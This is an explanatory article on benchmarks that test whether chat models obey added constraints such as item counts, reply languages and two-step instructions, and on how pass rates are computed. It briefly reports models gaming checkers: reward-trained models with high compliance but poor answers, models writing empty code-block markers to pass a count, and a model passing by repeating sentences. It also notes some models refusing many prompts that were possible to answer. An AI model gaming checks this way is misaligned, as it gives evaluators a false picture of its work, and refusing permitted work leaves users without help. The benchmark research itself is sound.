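# Testing whether chat models obey added constraints: item counts, reply languages and two-hop instructions

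## Base tasks, added constraints and the two pass rates

Instruction-following tests measure whether a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers in the way the user asked. The evaluator starts with an ordinary request, called the base task, and attaches one or more requirements, called added constraints, that limit how the model may answer. The evaluator then checks each constraint individually, regardless of the answer's quality.

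Suppose the base task is "suggest ways to save water", which any sensible set of suggestions satisfies. Adding "list exactly five options" imposes an item-count constraint, so a list of six good ideas now fails. Adding "reply in Spanish" imposes a reply-language constraint, which here requires an answer in a different language from the prompt. Adding "then rank them by cost" creates a two-hop instruction, meaning a request whose second step needs the result of the first, in this case the list to be ranked.

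One possible response to the full prompt is this:

> You can save water in these ways, listed from cheapest to most expensive: (1) taking shorter showers, (2) running the dishwasher only when it is full, (3) fitting aerators to the taps, (4) replacing the worn valve in a leaking toilet, (5) installing a low-flow shower head, (6) collecting rainwater for the garden, and (7) replacing an old toilet with a dual-flush model.

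Another is this:

> (1) Ahorrar agua. (2) Usar menos agua. (3) No gastar agua. (4) Gastar poca agua. (5) Cuidar el agua. De menor a mayor coste: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

A reader could act on the English list, but it has seven items instead of the five the user wanted and is in the wrong language, so it meets only one of the three requirements. The Spanish list appears to meet all three, but it is useless. Its items, in order of cost, are "save water, use less water, do not waste water, spend little water, look after water".

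Compliance is whether a response meets an added constraint, and task success is whether it does the base task correctly or well. Each is judged separately from the other. For example, *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) added style rules, such as a limit of 79 characters per line, to 500 small Python problems. The test cases that come with each problem measure task success, and a style checker measures compliance. A function can sort an array correctly and still contain a line of 100 characters. Task success is much harder to score for a request such as advice about saving water, which comes with no test cases.

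Users normally want a response that both meets the constraint and gives a substantive answer, so *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) counts a response as successful only if it does both. There is no agreed way to weigh one against the other when a response manages only one. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for the models that score responses during training, leaves open whether a poor answer that meets the constraint is better than a good answer that misses it. It works around the question by comparing only responses from the same model, which keeps quality roughly equal. It also drops some constraints that themselves damage the answer, such as requiring successive words to begin with successive letters of the alphabet. Compliance and task success therefore need separate scores, but a harsh enough constraint will still lower the quality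 of the answer.

### Instruction tuning and ratings of quality

A language model is a program trained to predict how a text continues. A chat model is a language model further trained to answer messages. Training on prediction alone does little to make a model follow instructions. Given "suggest ways to save water", a model without the further training may well continue with more exercises of the same kind, because many web pages list such exercises together.

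Developers change this through instruction tuning, which continues the training on requests paired with the responses they want. Earlier work had found that models trained on such pairs can follow general instructions, as Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *FollowBench*, a benchmark of constraint following. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also used human preferences, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The company started with prompts that customers had sent to an earlier GPT-3 model and hired about 40 labellers, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). The labellers wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to produce responses that the second model scored highly.

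Developers thus began to train models to follow instructions, but the labellers ranked whole responses. Evaluation mostly judged whole responses too. According to Jiang and colleagues, the dominant method at the time was to have human annotators or a strong language model judge a response for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. None of these criteria covers whether a response has five items, so the English list about water could score very well. A rater who notices the sixth and seventh suggestions may take off a point or may decide that more advice is better, and the final score does not show which.

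Raters can also mistake an attractive answer for one that follows the instruction. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces 419 pairs of outputs for testing language models as raters. In each pair, one output follows the instruction, while the other departs from it but may have qualities that make it look better.

### IFEval

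The usual starting point for testing constraints separately is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google and Yale introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They objected that human ratings are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that a model's ratings are only as reliable as the model. Some instructions are also hard to judge, because people are more likely to disagree about whether a text has "a funny tone" than about whether it has between 450 and 500 words. Zhou and colleagues therefore used only constraints that a short program can check, of which they chose 25 types.

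The benchmark has 541 prompts, each with one to three of these constraints. One prompt asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, that runs to at least 300 words, contains no commas and highlights at least three sections. The full prompt appears in the *IFEval* documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025), which extends the benchmark to French, Japanese and Spanish, reports that 305 of the original prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three. That makes 834 constraints in all, or about 1.5 per prompt.

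| Group | Types | Times used | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | 163 | use a given word a set number of times |
| Format | 6 | 157 | exactly N bullet points |
| Length | 4 | 143 | at least N words |
| Letter case | 3 | 89 | no capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | 67 | finish with a given phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | 66 | no commas |
| Combination | 2 | 65 | repeat the request, then answer it |
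| Content | 2 | 53 | add a postscript |
| Language | 1 | 31 | reply only in a named language |

IFEval has counterparts for two of the requirements in the water example. Its bullet-point constraint, which is an item count, and its reply-language constraint each appear 31 times. It has no counterpart for the ranking step. The nearest constraint type requires the model to repeat the request and then answer it, but a model can answer just as well without repeating the request first.

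IFEval's programs check only the constraints, not the base task, as Harada and colleagues point out in a comparison of benchmarks. The Spanish list about water would pass the item-count and language checks if it were laid out with bullet points.

Leading models now score close to 100% on this 541-prompt benchmark. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 95.9%, or about 22 failures, after correcting some flawed prompts. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe frontier models in general as near perfect on the benchmark.

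It is less certain how far that skill extends beyond IFEval's own prompts. Dong and colleagues wrote nine close variants of every prompt, for example by rephrasing the request or changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". They gave credit only when a model passed the original and all nine variants, and GPT-5's score fell to 78.4%. Some drop was inevitable because ten passes are harder to get than one, but a model that had fully mastered these constraint types would have lost very little. Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested models on constraints that earlier benchmarks had not used and concluded that most models overfit to a small set of constraints.

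A likely reason is that developers now use constraints like those in IFEval as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model gets credit each time a checker passes its response. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) warn that this may push models away from the main task. Consistent with that warning, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that models trained this way tend to combine high compliance with low response quality. A near-perfect IFEval score is therefore good evidence that a model can meet these 25 types of constraint in familiar wording, but no evidence that its answers are good.

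### Two ways to count

If a response meets two of a prompt's three constraints, the evaluator can credit those two or fail the whole response. Most studies report results both ways.

Let there be *m* prompts, and let prompt *i* carry *n<sub>i</sub>* constraints. Write *s<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 if the response to prompt *i* meets its constraint *j*, and 0 if it does not. The per-constraint pass rate is the share of all individual constraints that the model meets:

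$$P_{\text{each}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i}$$

The all-constraints pass rate is the share of prompts on which it meets every one:

$$P_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} s_{ij}$$

The product in the second formula does the work: a single zero turns the whole prompt into a failure.

If a model is given four prompts with three constraints each and meets 9 of the 12 constraints, its per-constraint pass rate is 75%. Its all-constraints pass rate depends on where the three misses fall. If all three fall on the same prompt, the model passes the other three prompts and the rate is 75%. If two fall on one prompt and one on another, the rate is 50%. If they fall on three different prompts, the model passes only one prompt and the rate is 25%.

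The same reasoning gives general limits. A failed prompt can absorb at most *n* misses, and a miss can sink at most one prompt. When every prompt carries *n* constraints, therefore,

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - n(1 - P_{\text{each}})\bigr) \;\le\; P_{\text{all}} \;\le\; P_{\text{each}}$$

With one constraint per prompt, the per-constraint and all-constraints pass rates are identical. With ten constraints and a per-constraint rate of 90%, the all-constraints rate could be anything from 0 to 90%. The per-constraint rate alone is therefore a weaker guide to how many responses meet every constraint when prompts contain more constraints.

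In the original IFEval results, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 met 83.57% of constraints and passed 76.89% of prompts. That is 137 missed constraints over 125 failed prompts, so most failed prompts missed only one constraint. Google's smaller PaLM 2 S met 55.76% of constraints and passed 43.07% of prompts, or 369 misses over 308 failed prompts. The two rates stay fairly close on IFEval largely because more than half of its prompts carry a single constraint. An all-constraints pass rate from IFEval is therefore not comparable with one from a benchmark that attaches eight or ten constraints to every prompt.

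Someone who feeds a model's output into another program needs the output to meet every constraint. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, treats the all-constraints rate as the one that matters in deployment, and EvalScope makes it the primary metric for IFEval. Someone trying to improve a model will want the per-constraint rate, broken down by type, to see which kinds of constraint the model fails to follow.

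The literature has no common vocabulary for the two measures:

| Source | All-constraints pass rate | Per-constraint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | prompt-level accuracy | instruction-level accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | hard satisfaction rate (HSR) | soft satisfaction rate (SSR) |
| Harada and colleagues | prompt-level accuracy | instruction-level accuracy |
| Vasileva | strict CSR | marginal CSR |
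| Xu and colleagues | task-level pass rate | constraint-level pass rate |

The terms "strict" and "instruction" change meaning from one paper to the next. In IFEval, a "strict" check takes the response exactly as written, while a "loose" check forgives small deviations. Either check can be used to compute either pass rate. In Vasileva's "strict CSR", "strict" means that every constraint must hold. "Instruction" is the more confusing term. In IFEval, Zhou and colleagues call each added constraint an instruction, so instruction-level accuracy is the lenient pass rate. Jiang and colleagues call the whole request, with all its constraints, an instruction. A reader who applies that meaning to IFEval will mistake the lenient pass rate for the demanding one.

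## Attaching constraints to base tasks

Suppose a model passes 90% of prompts with one constraint and 60% of prompts with three. The two extra constraints may have caused the drop, but the three-constraint prompts may also contain harder base tasks. To separate these explanations, an evaluator has to give the model the same base tasks with different numbers of constraints.

IFEval does not allow that comparison because each prompt has its own base task and its own constraints, so the task changes along with the number of constraints. Harada and colleagues make this criticism of both IFEval and ComplexBench, a 2024 benchmark in which some prompts ask for several steps in order. Both benchmarks still allow a fair comparison between models, since every model gets the same prompts, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of adding a second or third constraint.

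### FollowBench: one constraint per level

At each level, FollowBench keeps the base task and any earlier constraints and adds one more, up to five. One group starts with "Recommend 5 films to me". At level 1 the films must be Chinese, and at level 2 they must also date from before 1990. Jiang and colleagues assembled 820 instructions this way. For many of the open-ended questions, a language model proposed the next constraint and people selected or revised the result. Two annotators then checked each instruction, and a third settled any disagreement.

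The level is still an imperfect measure of how many constraints a model can handle. Each group adds its constraints in one fixed order, so a hard constraint at level 2 stays in the prompt through level 5. A constraint can also make the base task harder, so a model that knows little about Chinese cinema may fail at level 2 however well it follows instructions. For some of the questions, Jiang and colleagues picked the more challenging of the proposed constraints, which probably makes scores fall faster than a random choice would.

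The part of FollowBench that mixes different kinds of constraint is the closest to ordinary use, but it has only 17 prompts per level, so one prompt moves the score by almost six points. Harada and colleagues note that models sometimes score better on this part at a higher level than at a lower one. They attribute this to the small sample and the use of a language model as judge.

### ManyIFEval: a map of conflicts

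Harada and colleagues built a larger set, ManyIFEval, in which programs check every constraint. They took 216 base tasks from IFEval, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and wrote ten prompts for each task, one for each number of constraints from one to ten. This gives 2,160 prompts.

Ten constraints picked at random will often contradict one another. No response can be entirely in capitals and entirely in lower case, for example. The procedure avoids such prompts in three steps:

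1. Start with IFEval's 25 constraint types and remove those that combine badly with others or that models very rarely meet alone. This leaves 15.
2. Map the conflicts that remain among the 15. A limit on characters, for instance, can clash with a required number of paragraphs.
3. For each prompt, let a program choose only constraints that the map allows together.

For ManyIFEval, Harada and colleagues removed three constraints that were hard to combine with the rest: replying in a given language, repeating the prompt before answering, and giving two separate responses. They also left out multi-step requests, such as summarising and then analysing. ManyIFEval's results on stacked constraints therefore do not apply to reply languages or two-hop instructions. The remaining constraints cover keywords, length, layout, letter case, punctuation, and how a text begins or ends.

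Filtering out constraints that models rarely meet also raises the pass rates. Filtering out the awkward ones leaves those that fit together best, so a user who combines requirements without checking for clashes will probably see lower compliance than on ManyIFEval. The prompts grow more alike as the number of constraints rises. Any two sets of ten drawn from 15 types share at least five, and types with few conflicts appear more often.

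### CSE: random sets with rejection

The Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), by Vasileva, uses 36 constraint types and one to twelve constraints per prompt. It does not repeat a fixed list of base tasks at every count. Instead, the base tasks are all alike, each a short piece of writing on a topic such as renewable energy, so differences between them should largely average out over several thousand prompts. To make a prompt, a program goes through these steps:

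1. Draw a set of *k* constraint types at random.
2. Fill in their numbers, letters and words from ranges that stay the same for every *k*, such as a target of 40 to 60 words.
3. Shuffle the order of the constraints.
4. Test the set for known contradictions. If it finds one, discard the set and draw again.

Nine pairs of constraint types always clash, such as requiring a given number of integers and banning digits. Other pairs clash only at certain values. For example, six sentences of at least ten words each need at least 60 words, so they cannot fit into a response of exactly 50. The program also discards a set that bans a letter and requires a word containing it.

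The share of rejected sets rises steeply with *k*. A simple model explains why. A set of *k* constraints contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and one clash is enough to reject it. If each pair clashes with probability *c*, independently of the others, the expected share of rejected sets is

$$1-(1-c)^{k(k-1)/2}$$

With *c* = 6%, the formula comes within about one percentage point of the rates that Vasileva estimated:

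| Constraints | Pairs | Possible sets | Rejected in CSE | Predicted with 6% clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 58,905 | 32% | 31% |
| 6 | 15 | 1.9 million | 61% | 60% |
| 8 | 28 | 30 million | 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 45 | 254 million | 94% | 94% |
| 12 | 66 | 1.25 billion | 98% | 98% |

Even a pool with few conflicts thus produces mostly impossible sets of twelve. About 24 million possible sets remain at that size, which is enough to build prompts from, but they are not typical because constraints that conflict with many others become rare as *k* rises.

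Vasileva checked whether this also made the individual constraints in longer prompts harder. Vasileva measured each constraint's difficulty by its pass rate when tested alone, and found no significant difference in average difficulty between small and large sets. A drop at twelve constraints is therefore unlikely to come from harder constraints, although the mix of types still changes.

A pilot stage adds a second bias. Vasileva tried each constraint alone on three models, aimed for a pass rate between 20% and 80%, and dropped types that stayed below 5% or above 95%. This filtering was meant to leave room for scores to rise or fall, but it also removes many of the easy requirements that users make. CSE's pass rates are therefore a poor estimate of compliance with everyday requests, even for tasks with only one constraint.

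The set also includes 444 deliberately impossible prompts, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". None of the 15 tested models passed any of them, which is evidence that the checkers do not credit impossible combinations.

### ComplexIF: keeping what a strong model can solve

A list of conflicts catches only the clashes that its designers foresee. Xu and colleagues instead test each finished task on a strong model. Their benchmark, ComplexIF, places constraints at different points in a conversation and requires the final response to meet all of them. For the part that programs check, the construction runs as follows:

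1. A language model rewrites a request from an existing dataset as a bare task, with every requirement about the output removed. If no task remains, the request drops out.
2. A program draws one to three constraints from IFBench, the collection that Pyatkin and colleagues built from constraint types missing from earlier benchmarks. Six types that dictate the entire response never appear with another constraint.
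3. A simulated user plans a conversation of four to ten turns that asks only for content. A language model then works the constraints into those turns, and a program discards the task if any number or quoted phrase has changed.
4. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 plays the assistant and writes up to eight final responses. The task survives only if at least one response meets every constraint.

The fourth step catches clashes between a constraint and a topic, which a map of constraint pairs cannot do. It also discards some tasks that are possible but hard. If the strong model's eight tries are independent and each passes with probability *p*, the task survives with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>. That is over 99% when *p* is 50%, about 57% when *p* is 10%, and 15% when *p* is 2%.

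Since extra constraints lower *p*, the filter should remove more of the tasks with three constraints than of those with one. About 65% of the remaining pool had a single constraint, and Xu and colleagues selected a more even sample, which reduced that share to 46%. This sample still lacks the hard tasks that the filter removed. The surviving three-constraint tasks are those whose constraints happened to fit together, so ComplexIF probably understates how much adding constraints hurts performance. The final set also has 573 tasks with one constraint and only 215 with three, so the base tasks are not the same at each count.

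The choice of strong model also affects scores. Almost every tested model did better on the tasks kept using Claude Opus 4.6 than on those kept using GPT-5.4, by up to 12 points. The benchmark remains hard after filtering because a task needs only one success in eight tries to be kept. In an analysis of 1,168 tasks, 36% were not solved by any of the 14 tested models.

### Coverage of the three kinds of constraint

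Item counts are the easiest of the three kinds to find in these sets. ManyIFEval keeps bullet-point requirements, and CSE has a constraint requiring an exact number of bulleted items. In the FollowBench film example, the number five is part of the base task, so the group can't be used to measure the effect of adding it.

Neither ManyIFEval nor CSE includes a constraint on the reply language or a second step that depends on the first. CSE's constraints all apply to the response at once, and Vasileva leaves chains of steps to future work. ComplexIF has several turns that build on one another, but the conversation already contains the earlier replies. The tested model writes only the last one, so it never has to carry out both steps itself. Xu and colleagues report no constraint family for reply language.

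Reply languages can still be combined with other constraints. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with ordinary user requests and added constraints from four categories: content, format, language and length. Each step picked a category not yet in the prompt, added one or two constraints from it, and discarded the prompt if the result contained a conflict. Prompts at the highest level use all four categories, so they have four to eight constraints, including at least one on language. This suggests that ManyIFEval could have included languages and left them out for convenience. In MulDimIF, though, the numbers of constraints and categories rise together, so comparing its levels cannot separate their effects.

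### More than one wording

All these procedures can still give misleading results if each task appears in only one form. Ye and colleagues presented some constraints as a list and included others in the sentences of the request. Of the 18 models they tested, 15 did better with the list. The two groups contained different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that presentation affects compliance.

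Dong and colleagues tested this more directly. In a pilot, they took 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and varied the limit in steps of ten words. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail. Their full benchmark, IFEval++, has three variants of each of these types for every IFEval prompt:

- **Rephrasing** changes the wording but not the task or the constraints.
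- **Distractor addition** adds a compatible constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs, but scores only the original ones.
- **Reconfiguration** changes a value in the constraint, such as the number of words. If the constraint has no such value, it changes the task instead.

A language model wrote the variants and could have introduced errors, so a second model, given the scoring code, screened them. In a test on 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, the second model caught 2,997.

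The results below show how often each model passed the original prompt, the original together with the three variants of one type, and all ten versions. The last column gives the drop from the first score to the all-ten score as a percentage of the first. For GPT-5, a drop of 17.5 points is 18.3% of its first score.

| Model | Original | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigurations | All ten | Relative drop |
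|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

Those are the smallest drop and the two largest among the 46 models. The drops show that a single wording misses most of the prompts on which a model can fail. GPT-5 failed at least one version of about 117 prompts, but it failed only 22 of them in the original wording. The drops do not show that the variants are harder than the originals, because a model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only 66% of the time, which is less often than GPT-5 did. Rankings can also change. Gemma-3-IT-27B was 17th among the open models on the original prompts and seventh when it had to pass all ten versions.

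The distractors are directly relevant to stacking because they add a constraint without changing the base task or the scored constraints. For all three models in the table, scores dropped more with distractors than with rephrasings. An extra requirement can therefore lower compliance with the requirements already in the prompt, even when the new one isn't scored.

### A balanced set of 50 tasks

An evaluator can use a small set of 50 base tasks to study item counts, reply languages and two-hop instructions together. Each constraint is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations per task and 400 prompts in all.

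Each base task must suit all three constraints. "Suggest ways to save water" works because the answer is naturally a list, can be written in any language, and can be used in a further step. A request for a poem would not work. If a request already contains a constraint, the evaluator removes it first, so "Recommend 5 films" becomes "Recommend some films".

The number of items, the language and the second step can differ from task to task, but they should stay the same across the eight versions of one task. Otherwise, a model might fail one version only because it asks for eight items, which is harder than the five another version asks for.

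Overlaps also need attention. With "then rank them by cost", a model may list five options and then print all five again in order, and a program that counts list items will find ten. Asking for the cheapest option in a final sentence avoids the problem. "Write the whole reply in Spanish" likewise makes clear that the language applies to both steps. The water task then has these versions:

| Constraints | Text after "Suggest ways to save water." |
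|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) |
| 1 | List exactly five options. |
| 1 | Write the whole reply in Spanish. |
| 1 | Then name the cheapest option in a final sentence. |
| 2 | List exactly five options. Write the whole reply in Spanish. |
| 2 | List exactly five options. Then name the cheapest option in a final sentence. |
| 2 | Write the whole reply in Spanish. Then name the cheapest option in a final sentence. |
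| 3 | List exactly five options. Write the whole reply in Spanish. Then name the cheapest option in a final sentence. |

Across the 50 tasks, this gives 50 prompts with no constraints, 150 with one, 150 with two and 50 with three. Each constraint appears in 200 of the 400 prompts. The evaluator can compare compliance with the item count on the same 50 tasks when it is the only constraint, when it is combined with either the language or the second step, and when all three apply. The prompts without constraints give a baseline for quality and show how often a model offers five suggestions without being asked for five.

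Fifty tasks are enough to detect only large effects. If a model passes 80% of the 50 prompts in one combination, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Harada and colleagues found that about 50 tasks per count gave stable estimates, but they fitted one curve to all ten counts, or 500 prompts in total. Comparing results task by task helps because it cancels out differences between the base tasks.

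If one of the eight versions is impossible, the evaluator should replace the base task and all its versions. Deleting only the faulty prompt would leave fewer and easier tasks in the combinations with the most constraints. ComplexIF's filter probably has this effect. Adding two wordings of every prompt would raise the total to 1,200 and make the results depend less on phrasing, but the set would still have only 50 independent tasks.

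## Requiring a set number of items

To follow "list exactly five options", a model has to choose five relevant and distinct suggestions, keep track of how many it has written, and end the list after the fifth, even if it has a good sixth idea. A chat model writes its reply from beginning to end and cannot go back to delete an item. If it runs out of good ideas after three, it has to repeat itself, pad the list or stop short.

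A program can count the items in a reply, but it can't easily check whether five items are five different ideas, so the two checks need different methods.

### Exact counts, minimums and maximums

An evaluator who wants five items should ask for "exactly five". "At least five" also allows eight, and "at most five" also allows three. Most people would read a plain "list five options" as an exact count, but without "exactly" it is unclear whether a model that adds a sixth suggestion has failed.

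Minimums and maximums are easier to meet because the model doesn't need an accurate count. It can meet "at least five" by writing eight items and "at most 100 words" by writing 60. With an exact count, or a range such as 80 to 120 words, it can fail by writing either too much or too little.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, tested models on 1,000 instructions with limits on words, sentences, list items and other features. The instructions in their full dataset have about five constraints each on average. These are the per-constraint pass rates by type of limit:

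| Model | Minimum or maximum | Range | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 80.3% | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 56.1% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.8% | 41.2% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.1% | 41.8% | 34.5% |

The columns cover different requests, so the type of limit alone does not explain the gaps. Wen and colleagues treat yes-or-no rules, such as writing valid JSON (a data format), as counts that must equal one, so the exact-value column includes them too. Ranges contain no such rules, but their pass rates are also 19 to 30 points below those for minimums and maximums, so having a limit on both sides is probably a large part of the difficulty.

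### How IFEval counts bullet points

IFEval's item-count constraint requires exactly N bullet points in Markdown, a plain-text format in which a hyphen or asterisk at the start of a line makes a bullet. The checker counts the lines that start with a hyphen or a single asterisk, ignoring leading spaces, and the response passes if the total is N.

This rule counts markers, and the number of markers can differ from the number of options. Suppose the request is "Suggest ways to save water. List exactly five options", and the evaluator uses IFEval's checker with N = 5:

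| Response | Markers counted | Checker | Exactly five options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five options numbered 1 to 5 | 0 | Fail | Yes |
| Five options in one sentence of prose | 0 | Fail | Yes |
| Five bullets, two of which have two indented bullets giving details | 9 | Fail | Yes |
| Five bullets, then a horizontal line typed as three hyphens | 6 | Fail | Yes |
| Five bullets, then the sentence "As a bonus, collect rainwater" | 5 | Pass | No, six |
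| Five bullets that hold three ideas | 5 | Pass | No, three |

The first two failures come from using the checker with the wrong instruction. IFEval's prompts require bullet points, so a numbered list breaks the rule there. "List exactly five options" does not specify a layout, so a checker for it has to accept numbered lists and prose.

The closing bonus item can also pass IFEval's loose check when it has its own bullet. The strict check would count six bullets and fail the response. The loose check also tests the response without its first line, without its last line and without both, and passes it if any version has the right count. If the sixth bullet is the last line, removing it leaves five and the response passes. The loose check is meant to allow for an added introduction or closing remark, but it can also allow the extra item that the count constraint is supposed to catch.

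CSE's bullet constraint is narrower than IFEval's. It requires hyphens and tells the model not to use any other kind of list. In an audit of an earlier version of CSE, Vasileva found 101 failed responses that used asterisks instead. Those responses broke the stated format, so failing them is defensible, but it is not evidence that the models miscounted.

CSE also shows that models exploit checkers that count only markers. One of its constraints requires a set number of code blocks, which are sections marked off for computer code. In 82.4% of the responses that passed, the model wrote the markers with nothing between them. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the figure was 100%. Empty bullets are probably much rarer, because CSE's short writing tasks give a model little reason to include code. Still, passing a marker count doesn't show that the items have any content.

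### Counting markers and judging distinctness

A better procedure uses a program for the number and a reader for the meaning:

1. The program accepts every marker that the instruction allows. For "list exactly five options", these include hyphens, asterisks, bullet characters and numbers. It counts only the outermost level of the list and skips horizontal lines and empty items.
2. A person or judge model reads any text outside the list and looks for further options, such as the rainwater suggestion.
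3. If the response has no markers, the judge model copies each option onto its own line, and the program counts the lines.
4. A person or judge model compares the items in pairs and groups those that give the same advice. Five items make ten pairs.

The evaluator then records two numbers, such as "five items, three distinct". The first shows whether the model gave the required number of items, and the second shows whether it repeated any. A single combined verdict would not show whether a model tends to give the wrong number of items or to repeat them. The evaluator scores the items' relevance under task success.

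Scorers also need to define "distinct" before they start. "Take shorter showers" and "spend less time in the shower" are the same advice, but "fix leaking taps" and "fix leaking toilets" could count as one idea or two. One workable rule counts two items as distinct if a reader could follow one without following the other, which makes the repairs two ideas.

The evaluator could avoid steps 2 and 3 by requiring a fixed layout, such as one option per line and no other text. That makes the program's count more reliable, but it adds another constraint. A model could then offer exactly five options and still fail because it added an introductory sentence.

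### Items, sentences, paragraphs and words

Models almost always produce the right number of bullets when that is the only constraint. CSE's results, averaged over 15 models, allow a comparison with other things that a model can count:

| Required number of | Only constraint | Average over prompts with 1 to 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted items | 99% | 67% |
| Sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Paragraphs, each with a minimum number of sentences | 100% | 40% |

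Exact word counts are much harder to meet. When CSE requires a total such as 50 words, the average pass rate over the same mix of prompts is 15% or less.

Since models rarely miss a bullet count on its own, the lower average must come from prompts with several constraints. It is tempting to conclude that models lose count when they have other requirements to meet, but the partial scores suggest otherwise. Vasileva gives each response a score between 0 and 1 for how close it came, so that 48 words instead of 50 scores about 0.96. If *p* is the pass rate and *s* is the average score, the average score of the failed responses alone is

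$$\frac{s-p}{1-p}$$

*s* is 20 points above *p* for sentence counts but only 3 points above it for bullets. The failed responses average about 0.43 for sentence counts and about 0.09 for bullets. If CSE scores bullets the same way as words, a list of six bullets instead of the required five would get about 0.8, so an average of 0.09 means that most of the failed responses had few or none of the required bullets.

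Such failures have several likely causes other than miscounting. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible prompts that they failed, and some other models used up their output limit on reasoning before finishing the answer. So the drop from 99% to 67% is weak evidence that models miscount the bullets they write.

The first advantage of a short list over a word count is that the number is smaller. A 2% error in a 50-word reply is one word, which is enough to fail, but in a five-item list it is only a tenth of an item. A small number seems to be enough for models to get the count right when there is no other constraint, since they also get sentence and paragraph counts right without markers.

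It is also easier to stop at a set number of items than at a set number of words. A list can end after any item, while a text of exactly 50 words has to finish a sentence on the fiftieth word. If the list is numbered, the model only has to continue with "5." after writing "4.". Words in a text are not numbered, and models process text as tokens, which are often parts of words.

A model can still get counts wrong after checking them carefully. In one CSE prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. It drafted the sentences, counted the words and made corrections, but the final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, with two of the three pairs off by one. A model can also meet a counting rule by repeating sentences instead of writing distinct ones. Llama 3.1 405B passed the same prompt by repeating its first three sentences in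 reverse order at the end, and copying of this kind accounted for 19.4% of all passes on that constraint.

Wen and colleagues' results show a similar pattern to CSE's. GPT-4.1 met 69.6% of their constraints on structure, which include the number of list items and table rows, but only 45.6% of those on the number of words, characters, sentences and paragraphs. Seed-2.0-Pro met 79.1% and 61.4% respectively. Both groups are broad, so these results only roughly support the idea that items are easier to count than words.

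None of these figures shows how pass rates change as the requested list gets longer. Vasileva reports a single pass rate for all list lengths, so the 99% may not hold for a list of 40. An evaluator could test this by asking for 5, 10, 20 and 40 items on the same base tasks, once with bullets and once with numbers. If writing the numbers helps a model keep count, the gap in pass rates between the two formats should widen as the lists grow. Models may well start repeating items before they miss the count, because numbering makes it easy to reach 40 items but doesn't help a model come up with 40 different ideas. Checking that the items are distinct also takes much more work on longer lists, since 40 items make 780 pairs to compare.

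### Counting a list that already exists

Producing eleven items is a different task from counting the items in a given list, where the model may have to state the total without writing anything first. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) studied counting in seven open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a list in brackets and an instruction to return only the number of items in it.

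The lists had from 3 to 15 items. Each length had 20 lists of each of five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings of letters and digits. Every model received the same 1,300 prompts, one for each list.

Accuracy did not fall steadily with length. Qwen 2.5-32B, for instance, was right on every list of ten common words but on only one of the 20 lists of eleven:

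| Items in the list | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 65% | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Random strings | 90% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

The model tended to answer 12 for lists of 11 common words and 14 for lists of 15, so it favoured nearby even numbers. Each figure comes from only 20 lists, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 20 correct answers to one is not chance. Gemma 2-27B also did better on lists of even length. Llama 3.1-70B usually undercounted, and it miscounted every list of 11 or more common words.

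Random strings can test whether models miscount because they read text as tokens. A random string splits into about four times as many tokens as a common word, so under this explanation strings should be harder to count. All seven models did better on the strings than on common words. More tokens therefore do not make counting harder here, although the strings may have been easier for another reason, such as being easy to tell apart.

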